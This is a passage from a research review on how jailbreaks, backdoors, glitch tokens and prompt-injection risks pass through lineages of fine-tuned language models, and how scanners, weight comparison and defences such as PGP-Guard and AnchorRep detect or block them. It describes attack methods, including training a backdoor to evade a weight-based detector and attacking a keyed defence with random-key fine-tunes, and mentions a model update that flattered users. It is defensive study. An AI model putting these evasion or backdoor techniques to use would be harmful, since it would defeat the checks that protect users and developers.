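Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced models with known security problems through the software built on them. They started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged. The scanner checks for files that can run hidden code when opened, backdoors built into a network's architecture, and unsafe operations that execute when the model runs. It doesn't test for jailbreaks, glitch tokens or backdoors trained into the weights, so the study measures a different kind of vulnerability from those that fine-tuned models inherit through W₀.

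Inheritance was rare in the records. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a named parent, 57 (1.5 per cent) had a parent that was also flagged. (The study's summary could also mean that 57 of the 530 distinct parents were flagged.) 136 of the flagged models had 419 fine-tunes between them, 43 of which were flagged.

The 57 and the 43 should be the same number, because both count flagged models whose parent is also flagged. The two searches may have covered slightly different parent-child links, or one may be incomplete. Either way, very few of the flagged models on record have a flagged parent.

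Still, 43 out of 419 is about 10 per cent, compared with about 1.2 per cent of all the repositories the scanner had covered, so children of flagged models seem to be flagged more often than average. One likely reason is that people who fine-tune a model often save it in the parent's file format. The most widely used flagged model outside software testing, a small text classifier, had 24 fine-tunes, and only four had switched to a format that can't run code. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so the count of flagged children is probably too low.

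The study is more informative about exposure. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22 per cent, in the code of 5,040 public projects. The text classifier alone appeared in 449 projects and 82 online demonstrations. A reference doesn't prove that anyone runs the code, and the most frequently mentioned flagged model was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. But a reference in a developer's own code is better evidence of use than a download.

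They also found that programs written with different machine-learning libraries often end up calling the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch and load a model. A flaw in one of those functions could make systems fail together even if their models come from unrelated bases. The formula for two bases doesn't include this risk, because θ describes only the models, not the software around them.

### Traits that pass between derivatives through data

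Siblings can also come to share a trait their base never had. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. In the example summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats continues number sequences, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, mainly when teacher and student shared a base. A developer who trains on a sibling model's text might therefore import a fault that can't be found by reading the text. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, so full fine-tuning may pass on less. It would be risky to rely on that for OpenAI's models, because the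 company doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

### Does the attacker have to reach each system?

Two derivatives can fail together on an input only if both receive it. Suppose there are N deployed systems, a share s uses one base, and an input x reaches a share q of those in a given week. The expected number of failures is

N × s × q × θ(x)

If 2,000 of 10,000 systems are built on the base model and θ(x) = 0.7, the input would work on 1,400 of them. An attacker who has to send a jailbreak to each system separately, and reaches 20 of the 2,000 before anyone reacts, would cause about 14 failures. If the same input occurred in ordinary work and reached 90 per cent of the 2,000, about 1,260 would fail.

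Jailbreaks are likely to make derivatives fail mostly one after another, because the attacker needs access to each system and many private derivatives are open only to employees. Each attempt may also leave a record that helps other companies block the prompt. The attacker can still find a jailbreak once and reuse it, since derivatives inherit weaknesses from the base model. Each jailbreak mainly affects the conversation in which it happens, unless the model can act on other systems.

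Some backdoors need no such effort, because ordinary work sets them off. Hu and colleagues' backdoor is triggered by a file path, which the targeted company's own staff would supply, and Wen and colleagues' is triggered by length, so any long conversation would set it off.

Average failure rates are especially misleading for backdoors. Suppose one input in a million contains the trigger, and the backdoor still works in 40 per cent of derivatives. The average failure rate is then 0.4 in a million. If derivatives failed independently, two would almost never fail on the same input. But when one derivative fails on an input, another has a 40 per cent chance of failing on it too, which is a million times the average rate. Nearly all of the probability of joint failure comes from the variance of θ.

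Prompt injection can fall between the two cases. An attacker can hide an instruction in a popular web page once and reach every agent that reads it. The number of failures depends on how many agents visit before somebody removes the text. Hofer and colleagues' injections would also have to work across agents with different tasks and different weights. Their success rate on the larger Qwen3 models was at most 36 per cent.

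Glitch tokens are the clearest example of a flaw that ordinary input triggers, because the name of a software library can be a glitch token and anyone might type it. The consequences are usually small, as Tang and colleagues' benchmark test suggests.

One reason to expect this pattern is that developers should catch flaws that do obvious damage on common inputs, either in their own tests or soon afterwards through user complaints. The flaws that last long enough to spread through a lineage are more likely to be mild, or to depend on inputs that are rare in tests but common elsewhere, such as one company's file paths.

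## Are a few shared bases riskier than the alternatives?

A few shared bases make it more likely that many systems fail at once, but they don't necessarily make each system less safe. Computer scientists have argued for over twenty years about monoculture, a farming term that here means many people relying on one system. Philosophers joined the debate more recently.

### The argument about Windows

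Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. Dan Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why widely used products suffer more from viruses and worms. Attackers prefer a target that many people use, and an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches run the same product. Attackers have the same reason to target a popular base model. Faster spread is less of a concern for models because a jailbreak doesn't copy itself from one chatbot to the next, though malicious text could spread between agents that read each other's messages.

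Bruce Schneier, another of the report's seven authors, later listed flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). He wrote that one operating system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert staff have configured. He added that a network is mostly as secure as its weakest component, so a second system can give attackers another way in.

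Whether diversity helps therefore depends on what the attacker has to do. Suppose a company runs five AI systems, and each base model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that defeats every system built on it. The table compares one shared base with five bases whose flaws are independent.

| | One shared base | Five independent bases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one system fails | 10% | 41% |
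| Chance that all five fail | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Using five bases instead of one makes a leak four times as likely if any of the five systems could leak the customer database. But it almost removes the risk of fraud if all five systems check the same payment and a fraudster has to fool every one.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) worry about the second case in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They warn that several agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that the agents' agreement then looks like confirmation. Their example, in which five fine-tunes of one base model all miss the same fraud, is hypothetical, but they also cite an experiment by Estornell and Liu in which debates between similar models tended to settle on the majority view, whether or not it was right.

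Another objection is that there aren't enough alternatives. Bradner (2004) accepted that one flaw would put only about a tenth of an organisation's machines at risk if it used operating systems from ten vendors, but he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three. He called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant". The shortage is less severe for language models, since Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published capable ones.

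It may also be possible to add diversity without changing products. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider argue that a monoculture is a sensible defence when combined with automated diversity, where software makes each copy slightly different. Microsoft announced such a feature for Windows Vista in 2006. Fine-tuning does something similar by accident. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, it changed which GCG strings worked, but it was a much less effective defence against their guided search.

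### A better algorithm can produce worse decisions

The software argument is about rare disasters, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

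A small example shows how this can go wrong. Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Suppose a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. (This is the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider.) With a factor of 0.5 for the private rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm, a private ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. The results for one of the firms are:

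| This firm uses | The other firm uses | Average value of this firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Private ranking | Private ranking | 1.241 |
| Algorithm | Private ranking | 1.277 |
| Private ranking | Algorithm | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. With a shared ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first hire, whereas a private ranking would give it a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

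Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the private rankings are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in the example is only half a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm improves slightly more, to a factor of 0.44. The mechanism also depends on two firms being unable to hire the same person, which has no obvious counterpart in a jailbreak. But the conflict of incentives also applies to base models. A company that picks the most capable and best-tested base chooses sensibly for itself but increases the number of systems that one flaw can affect.

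### Does a shared component make systems fail on the same people?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with common components tend to fail the same people. They compared how often every system failed a person with how often that would happen by chance:

H = (share of people whom all the systems fail) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

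If two models each fail 10 per cent of people and both fail the same 3 per cent, H is 0.03/0.01, or 3. A value of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance predicts.

The first experiments tested the effect of shared training data. The researchers trained simple models on credit records and US census data to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each learned from a separate sample of the same size. H was generally higher with the same records, though there were exceptions. On the credit data, error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, so testing each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed the difference in H.

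Sharing a foundation model (a general model that others adapt) had less consistent effects. For images, the researchers built classifiers that detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were fine-tuned from CLIP (a general image model), some added a simple classifier to an unchanged CLIP, and the rest were trained from random weights. Those trained from random weights failed on the same people most often, even though they shared no foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much larger training set protected the others from doing so.

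For text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks. Failures overlapped most when RoBERTa stayed unchanged, as they had expected. But full fine-tuning produced about as much overlap as a method that left 99.92 per cent of the weights unchanged, so the number of unchanged weights does not reliably predict how much two models' failures will overlap. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that guided prompts transferred about equally well to LoRA derivatives and full fine-tunes.

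The text experiment did not include models trained from scratch. It also compared failures by gender rather than by individual, because the four tasks used unrelated texts. In both experiments the models did different tasks and nobody was attacking them, so the mixed results don't contradict the finding that adversarial prompts transfer within a lineage. The results show that models trained separately can still share failures, especially if their developers use the same narrow dataset.

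### A defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper with the hiring result.

They reject the most common objection, that one shared algorithm will shut some people out of every job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get a job, whether the firms share one algorithm or use ninety different ones. Sharing an algorithm may change which ten miss out, but a candidate whom one firm ranks second can still get a job at the next firm.

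Hedden and Raghavan also reject two objections about people's control over their own results. The first objection is that a single algorithm leaves applicants no way to improve their chances. They answer that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that having many algorithms mostly benefits people who have the means to send more applications. The second is that a single algorithm is easier to game. They reply that applicants facing many algorithms might still choose one firm and game its system.

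They do accept that separate algorithms can bring more information to a decision. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms sharing one estimate of the same quality. But firms sharing an algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates hired the best people. They doubt that building such an average is always practical.

They are most persuaded by the objection that a monoculture explores too little. If a shared algorithm underrates a candidate early on, nobody hires that person or discovers the mistake. They prove that, in a simple model where people repeatedly choose between two options, separate groups are more likely than one large group to produce enough evidence to identify the better option, given enough time. They add that sharing matters less if the algorithm deliberately tries uncertain options, as large online platforms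 do.

The reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, but security flaws have no fixed number of victims. One company's model can resist a jailbreak without another company's model having to fail. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit to their argument. They accept that identical juries would exclude more actors than independent ones, because every film award could go to the same actor, although competition between awards would reduce the effect.

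Their answer about gaming applies only partly here. An attacker who needs just one victim can pick the weakest of many systems, but one who wants to reach thousands benefits greatly if the same prompt works on all of them.

Two of their points in favour of monoculture do apply to security. They argue that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes every decision. Similarly, testers get more from examining one widely used base than from dividing their time among ten. The security counterpart to the averaging idea is that a company could send a risky action to models from several bases and proceed only if all of them approve, so that an attacker has to fool them all. But the company would pay for several models per decision and block more legitimate actions.

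### Separately trained models make many of the same mistakes

Adding bases reduces joint failures only if the new bases fail differently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

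Some of these models are related. In 97 per cent of such cases, a Llama model for images and text agreed with the Llama text model it appears to be based on. Across the Hugging Face models, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 points and sharing an architecture by about 8, after allowing for other differences. But accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when their developers and architectures differed. The highest agreement that Kim and colleagues mention, 99.9 per cent, was between a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection.

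Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measure. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two good models may both choose the most plausible one without sharing a flaw. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, using a different measure that accounts for the probability a model gives each answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models from five companies. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 firms using different models, the share fell to about 20 per cent, still far above the 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings were independent. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuitable for the job.

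Another of their tests supports the warning about redundancy. When one model graded another's answers, it tended to accept mistakes it would have made itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

In later theoretical work, *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail together. They separate shared mistakes that retraining on the same data can fix, such as those caused by random starting values, from those that need new data. If the data lack the necessary examples, every model trained on them may make the same mistake.

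Suppose one example in a thousand comes from a rare group. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none from that group, in which case every model trained on that sample will lack data about it. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls below 1 per cent. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but language models may have a similar problem because their developers collect much of the same web text.

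None of these studies used adversarial prompts. Tan and colleagues' results on such prompts suggest that a new base protects well against GCG strings but much less against guided prompts.

### Closed, open or several bases

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers without publishing the weights. If everyone used the same closed model, the monoculture would be stricter than with many derivatives of one open base, because all customers would use identical weights. But the developer could change the model for everyone at once. The table compares these two arrangements with a third, in which companies use several separately trained bases. Its entries are inferences from who holds the weights, not measurements.

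| | One closed model | Many derivatives of one open base | Several separately trained bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one flaw | Every customer, unless their own filters stop it | The derivatives that still have it | Mostly one base's users, but more if the cause is shared data or a shared tokenizer |
| Who can find it | The developer, and outsiders who can only send inputs | Anyone who downloads the base, including attackers | As for closed or open models, with testers' attention divided |
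| Who can fix it | Only the developer | The base's developer in new releases, and each derivative's maker | Each base's developer, and the makers of its derivatives |
| How fast | As fast as the developer acts, then everywhere at once | Unevenly, and in some copies never | Depends on the base, with fewer systems waiting for each fix |

The main advantage of the closed model is that its developer can fix a flaw quickly, which can outweigh the flaw's wider reach. Suppose a flaw in the closed model affects all 1,000 systems that use it, and the developer fixes it in two days. That makes 2,000 system-days of exposure. If the systems were instead derived from an open base, the flaw might survive in 400 of them. If their makers took 30 days on average to fix it, the exposure would be 12,000 system-days. The closed model would do worse only if its developer took more than 12 days.

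However, customers then depend on one company. They can't repair the model themselves if the developer is slow or disagrees that there is a problem. Outsiders can check a fix only by sending the model more inputs. A faulty update also reaches everyone as quickly as a good one.

With open weights, a derivative's maker can address a flaw without waiting for the base's developer. Researchers can also inspect the weights for faults that are hard to find by prompting, as Land and Bartolo did when they used the embedding tables to identify under-trained tokens. Attackers can use the same access to search for a jailbreak on their own computers, where nobody else sees the failed attempts. Whether this helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the flaw. A defender can use a list of faulty tokens immediately, but a company with a private derivative may not learn that a jailbreak exists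 until someone uses it.

Using several bases gives the best protection against the worst event. If the 1,000 systems were split equally among five open bases, a flaw specific to one base might survive in 80 derivatives instead of 400. But flaws could arise in any of the five bases. If each base had as many flaws as the single base did, the total exposure would be the same, spread over more incidents. Spreading it out would still be an improvement if 400 simultaneous failures did more than five times the harm of 80, as they might if the systems ran hospitals that normally take each other's patients.

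Shared causes weaken this protection. In the earlier example, each of five bases had a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If half of that risk came from something that affects all five, such as the same poisoned web pages, the chance that all five would have a serious flaw would be about 5 per cent, instead of one in 100,000.

It's also unclear who would create this diversity, since no single company decides how many bases are in use. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the harm from monoculture in hiring, because a firm that seeks out independent information can find good candidates its rivals overlook. A company that leaves the most popular base might similarly avoid some attacks, but most of the benefit of a less concentrated market would go to others. Companies have a more direct reason to pay for a second base when one of their models checks another, because a checker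 built on the same base is more likely to miss an attack that fools the model it checks.

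## Can an inherited weakness be found and repaired across a lineage?

Researchers can find some inherited weaknesses and repair them in a single model, but the repair doesn't spread to the rest of the lineage by itself. The maker of each derivative has to learn of the flaw, work out whether their model descends from the faulty one, and then change the weights or add a filter. Backdoors are the hardest to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger, whereas jailbreaks and glitch tokens show up in ordinary testing.

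### Comparing a derivative with its base

Anyone with the weights of both a derivative and its base can subtract the base's from the derivative's to get ΔW, which contains everything the derivative's maker added. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use ΔW to recognise triggered inputs while the model is running. For two matrices in each layer, they use singular value decomposition to split the change into separate directions and keep the 20 largest. Their software records how closely the model's activations align with each direction on ordinary traffic. It flags any input that falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it.

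Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. All the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of the nine combinations, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered completions, and false alarms stayed below 1 per cent. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent. They attribute the lower figure to trigger words that were common in the ordinary traffic, which would have made the recorded range too wide.

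An ordinary input can cause a false alarm if it sets a new high or low on any direction. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions, so this upper limit falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate may reach 1 per cent sooner, since one odd input can set records on many directions at once.

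This method can't reveal a backdoor until somebody uses it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in advance, without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to one token, the change to its early layers should act unusually strongly on that token, so each token is scored by how strongly the change acts on it. But fine-tunes of one base tend to amplify the same tokens, whatever they were trained to do. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score is above its average in a few clean fine-tunes of the same base, and finds that five are enough.

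The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with under half a billion weights. A version of the test that adjusts for the overall size of ΔW flagged none of six clean models. But an attacker who knows the test can defeat it. When Khilar added the test's score to the training loss as a penalty, the test missed the trigger in all eight resulting models. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on normal inputs didn't change.

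Neither method can find a backdoor that came with the base. If the backdoor is in W₀, it is also in the derivative, and the subtraction removes it:

(W₀ + ΔW) − W₀ = ΔW

Weight comparison can expose a malicious model in the middle of a lineage, as long as the tester has a clean ancestor to compare it with. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method on a model's full weights, without subtracting the base model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

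### Scanning the base itself

Without a clean reference to compare against, a tester has to look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model alone. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) does this for BERT and similar models. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the trigger, so a list of triggers found in the base model is still useful for testing its derivatives.

The search looks for words that greatly change a text's representation and make the representations of different texts nearly identical. In a clean BERT model, adding a word to a text barely changed its representation, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the two versions. In a backdoored model, adding a trigger lowered that similarity to 0.08. Different texts containing the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to each other.

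Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. Finding all the triggers was harder, and five rounds of searching found 77 to 86 per cent of the whole-word triggers. Zhao and colleagues evaluate the search by the share of triggers found and by running time, neither of which measures how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. The backdoors they tested also work by forcing triggered texts onto one fixed representation, which is what the search looks for, and a chat model's backdoor may leave a weaker signal.

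*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) presents a Microsoft scanner for models that generate text. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples. It samples text from the suspect model, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them by their effects on the model's output and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that inserts insecure code, where the output varies.

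Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³).

Other experiments suggest that memorised text is sometimes a weak clue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes 512 texts sampled without a prompt from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. This tested the sampling idea under one setting, whereas the full scanner tries 510 decoding settings, according to Khilar.

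The results of a leak test also seem to depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) ran a similar test on two backdoored versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The version trained on poisoned data produced the planted phrase in 31 of 39 samples, though never the trigger. The version with directly edited weights produced neither, perhaps because it had no poisoned documents to memorise.

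Tanveer's own scanner combines several tests and sorts models into three groups. The table gives its results on 22 models.

| | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner detected four of the five backdoored models with no false alarms when only its strongest label counted as an alarm. When "suspicious" also counted, it detected all five but flagged every clean model too. Tanveer refined the rules on these same models, so the scanner could perform worse on new ones.

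Comparing weights didn't reliably separate harmful changes from harmless ones. On Tanveer's anomaly scale, measured in standard deviations, the poisoned Llama reached 14.6 and a harmless fine-tune with the same LoRA settings reached 14.1. But comparing weights can catch changes that a quick behavioural check misses. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002 per cent of its weights. The model's most likely next token stayed the same on eight ordinary prompts, yet the altered rows scored up to 226 on the same scale. If a repository is supposed to hold an exact copy of a known model, any difference in the weights is suspicious.

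Even a good scanner would raise mostly false alarms across a large lineage if backdoors were rare. Suppose it detects 88 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones, and someone runs it on 100,000 derivatives, 100 of which have a backdoor. It would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so about 92 per cent of its alarms would be false. It makes more sense to scan the base thoroughly, since so many models depend on it, and then compare each derivative with the base.

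A negative test result doesn't prove that a model is clean. Khilar reviews cryptographic proofs that, in particular types of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test of the parameters. But for backdoors learned from poisoned training data, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that anything an attacker can install this way can also be reconstructed from the weights.

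### Making transferred prompts fail

A company that can't remove a base model's susceptibility to jailbreaks may still be able to stop prompts found on the base from working on its own model. Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard, which reorders and rescales a model's hidden units according to a secret key without changing the model's outputs. On fine-tunes of four bases, it cut the guided search's transfer success rate from 67–89 per cent to 18–31 per cent, a much larger reduction than circuit breakers achieved on the same bases.

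If the transformed copy gives the same outputs as the public base, every prompt that works on the base also works on the copy. So any protection must arise during fine-tuning, when the two copies could start to differ.

Reordering the hidden units can't make them differ under ordinary gradient descent. Let θ be the weights, L the training loss, and P a reordering that moves the units and their connections together, so that L(Pθ) = L(θ). The gradient is then reordered in the same way, and one training step with learning rate η gives

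Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

The right-hand side is the model the company would have trained anyway, with its units in a different order. It gives the same answers, and the same jailbreaks work on it.

That leaves rescaling. For example, in a network with two weights that computes y = w₂w₁x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't affect the output, but it changes how quickly each weight learns. The table shows one training step for an input of 1 with a correct output of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

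| | Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Starting output | Weights after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| Rescaled | (2, 0.5) | 1 | (2.05, 0.7) | 1.435 |

The two copies start with the same output and end with different ones, so rescaling could produce a derivative that is less like its siblings. A plausible explanation for the benefit is that rescaling makes some units change much more than others. Faster learning alone is unlikely to explain it, because a higher learning rate should then have a similar effect, and changing the learning rate barely affected transfer when Tan and colleagues tried it on one fine-tune.

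The defence also depends on keeping the key secret. An attacker who obtained it could transform the public base in the same way, fine-tune a few copies, and search for prompts that work on them. Even without the key, an attacker could make fine-tunes with many random keys and look for prompts that work on all of them. This would naturally extend the guided search, which already uses several fine-tunes of the base. A company also has to apply the guard before fine-tuning, so an existing derivative gets no benefit unless its maker trains it again.

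*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for finished models. It trains a LoRA adapter that makes a model's activations on harmful prompts less similar to those of a second, frozen model, called the anchor. Other terms in the training objective train the model to refuse harmful prompts and preserve its ordinary answers. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU.

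The researchers tested five defended models on 2,000 prompts that GCG had found on 20 source models. At most 1.1 per cent of the transferred prompts succeeded on any of them. The largest improvement was on Mistral 7B, where the success rate fell from 36 to 1.1 per cent. In the same experiments, circuit breakers made 77 per cent of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmless requests incoherent. AnchorRep caused no incoherent answers by this measure, but it made some models refuse more harmless requests. The increase was at most 7.7 percentage points on the main test for such refusals and 12.8 points for Vicuna 7B on another.

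Some attacks still worked. One that alters the embedding vectors directly succeeded on 40 to 88 per cent of requests to the two 14B models, although it requires access to the defended weights. TAP, which repeatedly rewords a request, succeeded on 42 per cent of requests to Llama 3 8B, down from 50 per cent before the defence. It needs only a chat window, so keeping the weights private wouldn't stop it.

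AnchorRep's threat model assumes that the source and target models have different architectures, but a fine-tune is much more similar to its base than two such models are to each other. A direct test for a lineage would use the base as the anchor, then attack the defended derivative with prompts found by attacking the base. There is some reason to think the defense would work. Among anchors from the same family as the defended model, those more similar to it protected it better, though anchors from other families worked best overall.

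However, the explanation behind the method is incomplete. Similarity on harmful prompts had a correlation of 0.91 with GCG transfer among pairs of models from the same family, but −0.34 among pairs from different families, where more similar models tended to have less transfer. Reducing similarity may not be enough by itself, and the push towards refusal may account for part of the protection.

### Tracing a flaw to its source

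When a tester finds a flaw in one derivative, they next need to find the ancestor that introduced it and that ancestor's other descendants. This can be quick with a complete family tree. In a chain of 16 models, the tester can find the source in about four tests by testing the middle model and discarding half the chain each time. This method assumes that the flaw is detectable in every model after the one that introduced it, so a backdoor that fades and later regains strength can lead the tester to the wrong model.

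The lineage tree is rarely complete because many uploaders to Hugging Face don't name a parent model. *modelDNA* identifies a model's base from its weights. For a 7B model, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape so that it can compare the weights one by one. It also compares the spread of the weights from layer to layer, the small vectors that rescale each layer's activations, and the largest singular values of some matrices.

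A statistical model turns these comparisons into a probability of descent. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and treats anything between 0.50 and 0.90 as inconclusive. In a benchmark of 15 published models and eight candidate bases, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it reported no false matches in the other 107 pairings. The benchmark is small, and its models come from organisations that document what they built on, so the tool may be less reliable when someone tries to hide a model's origin.

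Compression has little effect on the tool's ability to match a model to its base. A copy of Mistral 7B rounded to 4 bits had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Its estimates for one published merge were within 0.011 of the true shares. It can't detect distillation, and it may not distinguish between closely related bases, such as two versions of Mistral 7B.

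Ogawa and colleagues' method can be used on private models if the service returns the probability of each token in a supplied answer. It also infers which of two models came first, which matters when the flaw arose partway down a lineage. The 74 per cent accuracy applies when the tester has the actual fine-tuning examples. Someone tracing a vulnerability would usually have only similar examples, and with those the method still did better on average than one based on output similarity.

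It also assumes that the tester knows the root and every task used in the tree, that no intermediate model is missing, and that nobody merged models. Errors also accumulate along a path. If each link independently had a 74 per cent chance of being right, a three-link path would be entirely correct about 41 per cent of the time.

The right match threshold depends on the purpose. modelDNA's developers chose a strict one because they consider a false accusation of copying worse than a missed match. For a security warning, a missed match is worse, because it leaves a vulnerable model in use, while a false match only leads to an unnecessary test. Warnings should therefore also go to the makers of models with inconclusive matches.

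### Repairing the base and its derivatives

The developer of a closed model can withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside tests found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can force people who have copies to delete them. That model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

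The base model's developer can still publish a repaired version, and makers of derivatives can repeat their fine-tuning from it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on BERT. They trained a backdoored base so that the triggers they had found no longer changed its representations, then fine-tuned it on nine tasks. For comparison, they repaired each derivative instead of the base, by adding the triggers to its training examples with the correct labels. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for one type of backdoor on four of the tasks.

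| Task | No repair | Repaired base | Repaired derivative | Model without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| News topics | 91.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Spam | 35.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Offensive language | 100 | 45.6 | 31.1 | 30.9 |

The last column isn't zero because a normal classifier also makes mistakes. Repairing the base brought three of these tasks close to that level. On offensive language it left a noticeable gap, which repairing the derivative closed. Repairing the base once can therefore protect many new derivatives, though each maker still has reason to test their own model.

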